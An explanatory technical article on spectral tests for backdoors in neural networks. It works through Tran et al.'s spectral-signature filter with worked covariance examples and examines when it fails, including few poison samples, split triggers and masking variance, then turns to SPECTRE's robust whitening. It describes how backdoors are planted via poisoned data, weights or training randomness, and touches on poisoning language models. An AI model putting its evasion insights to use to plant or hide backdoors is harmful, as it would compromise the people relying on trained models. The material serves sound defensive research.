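# Limits of spectral methods for detecting backdoors in trained neural networks

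## What is a backdoor, and where could a test look for one?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden property that lets anyone who knows a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. Spectral methods test for backdoors by looking for a direction in which a large set of vectors varies more than it should. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced such a test and used it to find altered images in training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, including spectral ones, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume. The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers and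 tests that inspect different things.

### Classifiers, weights and representations

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, for instance loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". A neural network does this in layers. Each layer receives a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a table of numbers called weights, applies a simple curve or threshold to each result, and passes the new vector on.

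Training sets the weights. Usually, a computer fills the weight tables with random numbers, runs the network on examples with known answers (the training data), and repeatedly adjusts the weights to move the outputs towards those answers. Some methods keep one layer at its random starting values and train only what comes after it. Either way, the finished network depends on the data, the training algorithm and the random numbers the algorithm drew.

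An input's representation at a given layer is the vector that the layer computes for it. An image enters the network as thousands of pixel values, few of which are informative on their own. In the last few layers, the values are much more directly related to the image's category, so two photographs of aeroplanes can have similar representations even if they differ in nearly every pixel.

### The outsourced loan classifier

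Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train its loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, produces an approval. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to customers the bank would otherwise refuse.

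The bank's accuracy check misses this because it uses ordinary customer applications, which hardly ever contain exactly the right alteration by chance.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains the model and outputs a secret backdoor key. The second takes the key and any input, and returns a nearby input on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. The change to the input is called the trigger. It may be the same every time, like a sticker on a road sign, or the algorithm may compute a new one for each input.

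A backdoor differs from an ordinary weakness because it has a key, which lets the people who hold it exploit the network. Neural networks commonly have adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies after a small, carefully chosen change. Nobody has to plant these, and anyone with the skill can look for them.

### Three attackers

One kind of attacker controls part of the training data and nothing else. Suppose the bank trains the classifier itself on records it bought. The supplier could slip in a few hundred applications whose requested amounts end in an odd pattern, all marked "approve". This is called data poisoning. Tran and colleagues assume this kind of attack, in which the attacker knows the user's network design and training algorithm but does not run the training. In one of their examples, the trigger is a grey pixel near the bottom right of a picture of an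 aeroplane, which the network then classifies as a bird. As few as 250 poisoned images, 5 per cent of the chosen category, were enough to plant the backdoor. The network still classified 92 to 93 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, about the same as a cleanly trained one, and it put close to 90 per cent of the images with a trigger into the attacker's category. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a poisoned data set on a public repository such as GitHub for others to download.

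Snoogle is in a stronger position because it controls the whole training process and the weights it delivers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, drew attention to this kind of attacker with a classifier for American road signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a special sticker. The backdoor could survive retraining for another task, where the trigger still cut accuracy by 25 per cent on average. Gu and colleagues planted it by altering training images. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the closing account of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe other methods open to a malicious trainer, such as editing the weights directly or tampering with the network's design, for instance through a malicious activation function (the curve or threshold inside a layer).

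In some networks, an attacker can also plant a backdoor by controlling only the random numbers used in training. Suppose the bank supplies the data, prescribes the algorithm and checks that Snoogle followed it exactly, but Snoogle draws the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is enough to plant a backdoor in two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. Snoogle runs the prescribed algorithm on the bank's data, but draws the random weights from a distribution of its own design, with the key hidden inside it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, have since planted a different sort of backdoor in a class of deep networks by changing only how they generate the first layer's random numbers.

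Official guidance also covers interference with training randomness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists the random number generator among the things an attacker with control of the source code could modify. The example given is the Dropout Attack, which lowers a model's accuracy on chosen categories by manipulating dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random. The attack has no key or trigger, so it is sabotage rather than a backdoor, but a backdoor can also be introduced by tampering with training randomness.

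### Covariance in two dimensions

Real representations can have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show what a spectral test computes. Suppose a network represents each of ten training examples, all labeled "approve", by two numbers. Eight examples are clean and sit at the corners of a square, two at each corner. The other two are poisoned. The network has learned to react strongly to the trigger, so it places both at (5, 5).

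| Representation | Number of examples | Deviation from the mean | Distance from the mean along the direction (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), clean | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, −1), clean | 2 | (0, −2) | 1.4 |
| (−1, 1), clean | 2 | (−2, 0) | 1.4 |
| (−1, −1), clean | 2 | (−2, −2) | 2.8 |
| (5, 5), poisoned | 2 | (4, 4) | 5.7 |

The mean is the average of the ten vectors, which is (1, 1). The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the mean, and comes to 4.8 for each of the two. Their covariance is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive when the coordinates tend to rise and fall together, and here it equals 4. The covariance matrix puts these numbers in one table, with the variances on the diagonal:

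$$\begin{pmatrix} 4.8 & 4 \\ 4 & 4.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that keeps or exactly reverses its direction when the matrix multiplies it. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which its length changes (negative for a reversal). This matrix turns (1, 1) into (8.8, 8.8), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8.8. It turns (1, −1) into (0.8, −0.8), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so the data vary most along the top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. In the example, the top eigenvector runs from the clean group to the poisoned one, and along it the poisoned examples lie twice as far from the mean as any clean example.

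Without the two poisoned examples, each coordinate has variance 1, the covariance is 0 and both eigenvalues equal 1. No direction stands out.

Much of the literature uses singular vectors instead. If the ten deviations form the rows of a table with two columns, a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition finds the same two directions, as the table's right singular vectors, without first forming the covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the square of the corresponding singular value divided by ten, the number of examples.

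The numbers in the example make the poison easy for the test to detect. The two groups lie about seven units apart, while the clean group has a variance of only 1 in every direction. With a smaller gap or a more scattered clean group, the top eigenvector might be unrelated to the poison.

### Representations or weights

The same arithmetic works on any set of vectors, and a neural network offers two obvious ones.

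A tester can run a data set through the network and record each example's representation as a row of a matrix. Tran and colleagues examine this matrix separately for each label. They also tried the test on the raw images and found the signal too weak to detect. Pictures of birds differ in so many ways that one odd pixel has little effect on the covariance. But the trigger by itself is strong evidence for the label, so training tends to amplify the network's response to it, and the representations of poisoned images differ more from those of clean ones in the later layers.

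This kind of test can expose poisoned examples only if the inspected data contain some. The bank that bought its classifier from Snoogle has its own held-back applications, all of them genuine. Their representations would resemble the eight clean points, with no direction that stands out, even if the network would map an application with the trigger to (5, 5). If the attacker tampered only with the training randomness, even the complete training set would contain no poisoned group for the bank to find.

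A tester can instead examine the weights. Each unit in a layer has its own row of weights, and a spectral test can treat these rows as vectors. This requires no data, and an attacker cannot defeat the test by shuffling the units, because reordering the rows or columns of a matrix does not change its singular values. However, honest training also produces weight matrices with a few dominant directions, so a large singular value is weak evidence of a backdoor unless the tester knows what values are normal.

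One remedy is to compare the suspect model with a trusted copy. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) subtracts the weights of a clean reference model from those of the suspect and checks whether the difference is concentrated in a few directions. The paper describes this as an adaptation of the 2018 method to weights, not a reproduction of it.

Another remedy is to train a detector on models already known to be clean or backdoored. One TrojAI team computed singular values and simpler statistics of the weights, then trained a classifier on them to tell the two kinds of model apart. Reese and colleagues report its results as an AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Over seven rounds of tests the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, and it fell as the models grew larger. Detectors of this type have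 done better on low-rank adapters, the small sets of extra weights with which people customise language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites earlier work that reached an AUC of 1.00, but that detector had to learn from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each underlying model, a collection few buyers have.

Networks with a random first layer are a special case because the tester knows the distribution that honest weights come from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls this "a natural null hypothesis" for detection. If each weight is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the covariance matrix of the rows should be close to one with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. This is about as good a standard of comparison as a tester could have, yet Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box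 proofs of undetectability, in which the tester sees every weight, concern networks of this type.

### Poisoned examples and backdoored models

Asking whether a model has a backdoor is different from asking which examples in a training set are poisoned, though people often confuse the two questions. NIST classifies the remedies separately, as "model inspection" and "training data sanitization".

The bank has to examine the model itself, as did TrojAI. The programme left the search for poisoned data mostly outside its scope because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. For its tests, it built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and had competing teams identify the backdoored ones. False alarms were a persistent problem. Detectors reacted to networks that were merely bad at some category, or that had adversarial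 examples nobody had planted. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from unpoisoned data, such as always associating cows with grass. An outsider can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that unusual weights don't prove a model has a backdoor either.

Someone who holds the training data and can retrain the model can look for poisoned examples, delete the suspects and train again. But even if the training data is clean, the model can still have a backdoor if the attacker edited the weights or chose the random numbers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that filters based on spectra or activations work against many kinds of poisoned training data, while attacks on the parameters or the supply chain call for checks on where a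 model came from.

The 2018 algorithm looks for a backdoor in the training examples. For every label, it removes a set number of the examples that lie furthest out along the top singular vector, whether or not anyone has tampered with that label. The user then retrains on the rest. The algorithm does not determine whether the network that computed the representations has a backdoor.

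## How does the spectral test find poisoned training examples?

The 2018 algorithm needs a network that has already learned the backdoor. Tran and colleagues train the network on the whole suspect data set, including the poisoned examples, and then use its representations to find the examples with the trigger. This works if the distance between the poisoned and clean examples is large enough compared with the ordinary spread within a class.

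### The algorithm step by step

The user supplies the training set, a network design, a choice of layer and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples in a class. The steps are:

1. Train the network on all the data.
2. Take the examples with one label and record the representation of each at the chosen layer.
3. Average these vectors and subtract the average from each one.
4. Find the top right singular vector of the resulting table, the direction in which the class varies most.
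5. Score each example by the square of its projection onto that direction, which is its squared distance from the average along it.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then retrain on what remains, starting from fresh random weights.

In the earlier example of ten loan applications, eight are clean and two are poisoned at (5, 5). The top singular vector runs along (1, 1). The clean applications score 0, 2 or 8, and the poisoned ones score 32. If the user assumes two poisoned examples, the algorithm removes three: both poisoned applications and one of the two clean ones at (−1, −1). That clean application scores fairly high because squaring discards the sign. The sign must be discarded because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) describe the same axis, and the calculation doesn't show which side the poison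 is on.

The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin, but it makes the algorithm discard clean images. With ten classes of 5,000 images and an assumed 250 poisoned ones, the algorithm removes 375 images from every class. If the attacker poisoned only one class, at least 3,500 of the removed images are clean, about 7 per cent of the data.

The assumed number of poisoned examples is a bigger difficulty, because a defender rarely knows the true number. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, call the assumption impractical and remove a fixed percentage of the data instead. They studied models that process program code, for which the 2018 test has become a common defence, and found that the usual settings were not the best ones in two thirds of their attack scenarios. In one scenario, the backdoor still worked every time after the standard filter,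 while a different configuration cut its success rate to 4.29 per cent. Recent comparisons still avoid the problem. For example, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, gave SPECTRE both the attacker's label and the number of poisoned examples when they tested it. SPECTRE is a successor to the 2018 method that adds whitening, which rescales the data so that normal variation is equal in every direction.

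*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) still uses the spectral score, applying it to medical images, but converts it to a rank within each class because raw scores from different classes are not comparable. The drawback is that some examples always rank highest, even in a class with no poison, so the evaluation includes data sets with no poison at all.

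### Where the idea came from

The method comes from robust statistics, which studies how to get accurate estimates when someone has corrupted part of the data. A typical problem is to estimate the average of a set of points after an adversary has replaced a small share of them. Diakonikolas and Kane explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) why this is hard when the points have many coordinates. The false points can move the average a long way even when none of them can be identified individually. But if they all shift the average in the same direction, they increase the variance in that direction, which is visible in the covariance matrix.

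Diakonikolas, Li and four colleagues had turned this into an efficient filter in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). One version handles Gaussian data whose variance should be 1 in every direction. It computes the sample's covariance matrix and checks whether any eigenvalue is far from 1. If none is, it returns the ordinary average. Otherwise, it uses the top eigenvector to decide which points to discard, then repeats the process.

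The 2018 algorithm also uses the eigenvector but has no such standard, because nobody knows what covariance the representations of clean birds should have. It therefore can't check whether a class looks normal and stop if it does, so it makes one pass and removes the number of examples the user specified.

### The guarantee

Tran and colleagues treat a poisoned class as a mixture F of two distributions. A share 1 − ε of the examples comes from the clean distribution D, and a share ε from the poisoned distribution W. Let μ<sub>F</sub> be the mean of the mixture and v the top eigenvector of its covariance matrix. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if there is some threshold t > 0 for which

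$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F,v\rangle|>t\,\big]<\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{X\sim W}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F,v\rangle|<t\,\big]<\varepsilon .$$

The angle brackets denote the projection of one vector onto another. In words, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie farther out than t, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie closer in. If 250 of the 5,000 examples in a class are poisoned (ε = 0.05), removing every example beyond t would miss at most 12 poisoned examples and remove at most 237 clean ones.

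The algorithm doesn't have access to t, so it removes a fixed number of examples instead. The definition allows up to 487 examples beyond t, but the algorithm would remove only 375, so in the worst case many poisoned examples could remain. The definition therefore gives a reason to expect the algorithm to work, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The main lemma shows that the two groups are ε-spectrally separable if each has variance at most σ² in every direction and the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. The table applies this condition to a class of 5,000 with σ = 1.

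| Poisoned share ε | Poisoned examples | Distance between means that suffices | Variance the gap adds along its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 250 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 50 | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 77.5 | 6.0 |

The last column hardly changes. At the required distance, the gap always adds nearly six times the largest variance within either group. Fewer poisoned examples add less variance at a given distance, so they have to lie further away to add the same amount. If an attacker uses a tenth of the poison, the guarantee still applies only if the gap grows by a factor of about 3.2.

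### Why the gap shows up in the top eigenvector

Write Δ for the difference between the two means, and S for the average of the two groups' own covariance matrices, weighted by their shares of the class. The covariance matrix of the mixture is

$$\Sigma_F=S+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

S measures the spread within the groups, and the second term comes from the gap between their means. ΔΔᵀ is the table of all products of two coordinates of Δ. The second term adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between the means to the variance along the gap, and adds nothing at right angles to it.

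We can check the formula on the loan applications. The poisoned share is 0.2 and the means differ by 5 in each coordinate, so the second term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 in every cell. The clean group has variance 1 in each coordinate and makes up 0.8 of the data, so it adds 0.8 on the diagonal. The two poisoned applications are at the same point, so their spread adds nothing. The total is 4.8 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, which matches the matrix computed directly from the ten points.

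The rest of the proof shows that v must point roughly along the gap between the means, and that this is enough to tell the groups apart. Suppose σ = 1, ε = 0.05 and the squared distance is 120, the smallest the lemma allows. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 5.7 to the variance in its own direction. Variance is highest along v, the top eigenvector, so it is at least 5.7 there. Spread within the groups accounts for at most 1 of this, so the gap must contribute at least 4.7. The means must therefore be at least 9.9 apart along v, out of a full distance of about 11.

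Along v, the clean mean then lies about 0.5 from the overall mean and the poisoned mean about 9.4. If the threshold is halfway between them, at roughly 5, an example must lie nearly 4.5 standard deviations from its own group's mean to fall on the wrong side. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of any distribution with finite variance lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. This limits the share on the wrong side to just under 5 per cent of each group, as the definition requires.

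These constants are not exact boundaries. At a poisoned share of 10 per cent, the same steps need a factor of about 7.4 instead of 6. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary and say that others would not change the meaning of the result. They also prove a version for finite samples, which raises the factor to 10 and requires a poisoned share below one quarter. The number of examples it needs grows slightly faster than the number of coordinates divided by ε, and the result holds with a probability of at least 9 in 10.

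Chebyshev's inequality is also very conservative. If the groups followed a bell curve, fewer than one example in 100,000 would lie 4.5 or more standard deviations from its group's mean. Real groups may therefore separate at a much smaller distance than the lemma requires, so a gap below the bound doesn't prove that the test will fail.

The main advantage of the spectral test over simpler tests is that the distance it requires between clean and poisoned examples does not depend on the number of coordinates. If representations have 64 coordinates, each with variance 1, a typical clean example lies about 8 from its class average because small deviations in 64 directions add up. A vector's length is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs to a group 11 away. A random direction does no better, since it typically picks up only an eighth of the gap. Tran and colleagues plotted lengths, projections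 onto a random direction and projections onto the top singular vector for 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. The lengths overlapped substantially, and only projection onto the top singular vector separated the groups.

### Why the test needs learned representations

Nothing in the lemma refers to neural networks. It applies to any vectors, including raw images, but there the gap is too small.

In raw pixels, ordinary differences between images can produce far more variance than a one-pixel trigger. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves the image by at most √3. If 5 per cent of the images are poisoned this way, the trigger adds at most 0.05 × 0.95 × 3, or about 0.14, to the variance in any direction. If pictures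 of birds differ in overall brightness, so that all 3,072 values rise or fall together with a standard deviation of 0.1, this alone produces a variance of about 31. The top singular vector will then reflect differences in brightness rather than the trigger.

The test failed on raw images even when Tran and colleagues kept the trigger in one place by turning off augmentation, the usual random flipping and shifting of training images.

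They expect a larger gap inside the network because training amplifies whatever helps to predict the label. Consider a poisoned aeroplane with the label "bird". Nearly everything in the picture is evidence for "aeroplane", and thousands of unaltered aeroplanes in the training set reinforce that. Only the trigger accounts for the label "bird". To fit such examples, the network must respond to the trigger, a single pixel, strongly enough to outweigh the rest of the image. The same response appears in every poisoned example, so it shifts them all in the same direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) restates this in terms of similarity: as the network learns the link between trigger and label, poisoned examples come to resemble one another more than they resemble clean members of the class.

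This is an intuition, not a theorem. It explains why a gap should exist, but not why it should be as large as the lemma requires, because the network only has to move a poisoned example far enough for the last layers to change their output. Later theory supports the general idea. For a model with a single trainable neuron, Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, proved that training on poisoned data creates a trigger detector, that clean training does not, and that a frozen random feature in high dimensions almost entirely lacks one.

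*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which Mądry also co-wrote, points out that the 2018 method and similar ones assume "latent separability", meaning that clean and poisoned examples lie apart in the network's representations. The paper argues that a trigger is just another feature of the data. In one demonstration, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to another picture then pushed the network towards "cat". In principle, nothing distinguishes such a hat from a natural pattern, so any defence has to assume something about the data or the attack.

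Instead of assuming a gap, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output changes, on examples with that feature, when the training set gains one more such example. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one. Like the amplification argument, this assumption relies on the trigger's unusually strong effect on the model, but it does not require that effect to create distance between two groups of vectors.

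### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, then a standard type of deep image classifier. Each trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L, in a random position and colour. They chose eight pairs of categories, four by hand and four at random. For each pair, they added 250 or 500 altered images from one category to the 5,000 genuine images of the other. They call these amounts 5 and 10 per cent.

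The test used representations from the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the output. Several later layers worked, but this one removed the most poisoned images on average. A real defender could not choose a layer this way, because the comparison requires knowing which images are poisoned.

The table gives some of the results. Attack success is the share of triggered test images that the network puts in the attacker's category. A network trained on clean data also makes some of these mistakes, and the last column gives its share.

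| Attacker's category | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

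The algorithm removed every poisoned image in 20 of the paper's 36 ResNet runs. After retraining, the attack's success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above its rate on a clean network, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93 per cent. Results were similar for a second network design, VGG, where at most 23 of 500 poisoned images remained after filtering.

The runs with 250 poisoned images also fit the amplification argument. In twelve of the eighteen, the backdoor initially worked more than 95 per cent of the time, and the filter missed at most one poisoned image per run. In the other six, the network had learned the trigger less well, and the filter missed between 1 and 57, as one would expect if the trace comes from the network's response to the trigger. This also limits the damage, since the poison that is hardest to find has had the least effect. Even the 57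 images left in the worst run were too few to restore the backdoor. In general, though, the number left over is not a dependable measure. For code models, Le and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples removed was only weakly related to the attack's success after retraining.

The published statistics also allow a rough comparison with the lemma. For two of the attacks, Tran and colleagues report that the poison moved the average representation of the class by 6.2 (aeroplanes labelled as birds) and 7.3 (cars labelled as cats). If these figures come from 500 poisoned images among 5,500, each shift is one eleventh of the gap, so the gaps were about 68 and 81. The singular values of the clean classes imply a σ of about 17 for birds and 14 for cats, for which the lemma would require much larger gaps, of about 137 and 117. Yet the top singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613 for birds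 and from 1,017 to 1,884 for cats, while the next one rose much less. The test therefore had a clear signal in these cases even though the lemma's guarantee did not apply.

### The reviewers' objections

In their published reviews, the conference reviewers found the idea in Tran and colleagues' paper interesting but the evidence thin. Two of the four objected to the narrow range of data and network designs. One also noticed an inconsistency about how much poison the attack needs. The paper presents 250 images as enough, but then states that for its two illustrated triggers, 5 per cent poison did not meet its standard of roughly 90 per cent success, while 10 per cent did.

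A deeper objection was that a class may naturally contain several groups, as a class of mammals might contain bears, dogs and cats. In the covariance formula, two equal halves of a class whose means lie a distance δ apart add δ²/4 to the variance between them. A poisoned group that makes up 5 per cent of the class adds only 0.0475 times its own squared gap, so it has to lie about 2.3 times as far away to add as much variance. If it lies closer, the top eigenvector may point from the cats to the dogs rather than towards the poisoned examples.

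In the published paper's one experiment of this kind, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and poisoned it with cars. The algorithm removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When pets were instead labelled as cars, at most six poisoned images remained. One reviewer was still unconvinced after Tran and colleagues replied, because the experiments had not covered harmless outliers or classes with sharply distinct groups. Variation within a class is still a central problem for this kind of detector. Yang and colleagues report that their method finds more than 99.5 per cent of poisoned images on average across twelve attacks, but it first uses a small set of known clean images to account for such variation.

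The reviewers also complained that nobody had tested the algorithm against an attacker who knew about it. Tran and colleagues describe spectral signatures as "a certain barrier" to the design of backdoor attacks. They write that to create an undetectable attack, someone would have to rule out the existence of these signatures or argue that backpropagation (the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights) will never create them. Evading detection is easier than their experiments suggest. All the triggers were fixed marks on mislabelled images, and none of the attacks tried to keep the poisoned representations close to the clean ones. Detection worked much worse in later tests on less conspicuous poison. For code generators and poison with no explicit trigger, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports a best F1 score, a measure that combines missed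 examples and false alarms, of 0.34 out of 1. The barrier also applies only to attackers who poison data, not to those who tamper only with the training randomness.

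## When does the spectral test miss poisoned examples?

The 2018 test can find poisoned examples only if the top eigenvector points towards them. This requires the gap between the clean and poisoned means to add more variance than the clean examples have in any unrelated direction. The gap adds variance equal to ε(1 − ε) times its squared length, where ε is the poisoned share of the examples. The test can therefore fail if the attacker uses few examples, the gap is small, or the clean examples vary widely in some other direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) encountered all three problems when they tried the 2018 algorithm on a wider range of attacks. Their method, SPECTRE, fixes many of the failures.

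### Too few poisoned examples

Hayase and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a one-pixel trigger on pictures of trucks labelled as deer. When they added 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 genuine deer, the 2018 algorithm removed 471, and the attack's success rate fell from 94 per cent to 0.4 per cent after retraining. When they added 250, it removed only 103 and the attack still worked 88 per cent of the time, and when they added 125, it removed none.

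Those 125 images planted a backdoor that worked 63 per cent of the time. After filtering and retraining, it worked 83 per cent of the time. Every image the algorithm removed was a genuine deer, so the poison made up a larger share of what was left. But that share rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent, and each success rate comes from a single training run, so chance may account for much of the increase in success. In this experiment, the attack lost its effect when the number of poisoned images fell to around 30. With roughly 60 to 250, it worked and the test missed most or all of the poison.

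These results are worse than those of Tran and colleagues, whose filter never missed more than 57 of 250 poisoned images. Both teams used one-pixel triggers, similar networks and the same data set, so success against one attack does not reliably predict success against another.

The test can also fail abruptly. In another experiment, the poisoned images were real deer with correct labels, altered to make the network rely on an added mark. In one version of this attack, the 2018 algorithm removed all 250 poisoned images. When there were only 125, it removed just one, although the backdoor still worked 84 per cent of the time. The covariance formula suggests why. Halving the number of poisoned images roughly halves the variance that the gap adds. Once this falls below the largest variance among the clean examples, the top eigenvector points in a different direction, and the test ranks examples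 by something unrelated to the poison.

Larger training sets make the problem worse if the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't grow with them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number needed to backdoor a language model hardly depends on the amount of training data. The poisoned share then shrinks as the data grow. By the 2018 lemma, 250 poisoned examples need a gap of 11 standard deviations in a group of 5,000, and a gap of 110 in a group of 500,000.

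### A gap that is too short

A backdoor can work without moving all the poisoned examples far in the same direction. Hayase and colleagues tested attacks that used two or three different pixels as triggers. When an attack used three pixels and 500 poisoned images, the 2018 algorithm removed 147 of the images, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time after retraining. The poisoned representations had split into several clusters. Each cluster added variance in its own direction, so no single direction had as much as one compact group would have given it.

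Spectral tests assume latent separability, which means that the representations of clean and poisoned examples form separate clusters. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that many published attacks produce this separation, but showed that attacks don't have to produce it.

If the representations of poisoned and clean examples do not differ, rescaling the data or testing more directions cannot help. These changes may help when the representations do differ but the test uses the wrong direction.

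### Clean variation that hides the gap

Suppose a network represents each of ten loan applications by two numbers. Eight are clean, with two at each of the points (6, 1), (6, −1), (−6, 1) and (−6, −1). The other two are poisoned, and both lie at (0, 5). The first number might reflect the size of the loan, which varies widely among clean applications. The second hardly varies unless the trigger is present.

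The average of all ten is (0, 1), and the covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 28.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 4.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector lies along the first coordinate, where the poisoned applications are exactly average, so they score 0, the lowest possible score. Every clean application scores 36. If the user assumes that two applications are poisoned, the algorithm removes three clean ones, and the poisoned share rises from 20 to 29 per cent.

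Yet the poison is easy to see along the second coordinate, where the clean applications have a standard deviation of 1 and the poisoned ones lie 5 away from the clean mean. The plain test misses this because it compares raw variances, and the first coordinate has the larger variance.

Whitening removes the first coordinate's advantage. It divides the first coordinate by 6 and leaves the second unchanged, so that the clean examples have variance 1 in every direction.

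| Representation | Number | Score in the plain test | Position after whitening | Score after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±6, ±1), clean | 8 | 36 | (±1, ±1) | 1 |
| (0, 5), poisoned | 2 | 0 | (0, 5) | 25 |

The variances are now 0.8 along the first coordinate and 4.8 along the second, so the top eigenvector points from the clean mean to the poisoned applications. The last column gives each application's score, which is its squared distance from the clean mean along this direction. Both poisoned applications are among the three with the highest scores.

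When the directions of large and small variance don't line up with the coordinates, the same operation uses the whole covariance matrix. It replaces each representation *h* with

$$\Sigma_c^{-1/2}(h-\mu_c),$$

where μ<sub>c</sub> and Σ<sub>c</sub> are the mean and covariance matrix of the clean examples.

Hayase and colleagues conclude that this kind of masking is common in real representations and explains most of the failures they saw. In one attack, the trigger was a regular wave pattern across the image. With 500 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 97.5 per cent of the time, so the network had clearly learned the trigger. But the 2018 algorithm removed only 19 of those images, compared with 471 of 500 for the one-pixel trigger.

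### How SPECTRE estimates what is normal

The example used the mean and covariance of the clean applications, which a real defender does not have. Ordinary whitening, which uses the covariance of all ten applications, would cancel the extra variance that the poison adds along its own direction. Dividing the two coordinates by √28.8 and √4.8 would give the whole set a variance of 1 in every direction, so the choice of top eigenvector would be arbitrary.

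SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics to estimate the clean mean and covariance from the contaminated data. The estimator comes from the same line of work by Diakonikolas, Li and their colleagues that inspired the 2018 test. It assumes that clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution, whose covariance determines how often extreme values occur. A small group of distant points produces more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance would.

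The estimator first pairs up the examples and takes differences, which cancels the unknown mean. It whitens these differences with a provisional covariance matrix and checks whether any quadratic function of the coordinates varies more than it would for Gaussian data. If one does, the estimator discards the examples with the most extreme values of that function and estimates the covariance again. Once no such function remains, it uses the resulting covariance to whiten the original data and then estimates the mean with a similar filter.

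The number of examples the estimator needs grows with the square of the number of coordinates, divided by the square of the poisoned share. The representations in Hayase and colleagues' experiments had 4,096 coordinates, whose square is nearly 17 million, but each class had only about 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the data onto a small number *k* of its top singular vectors.

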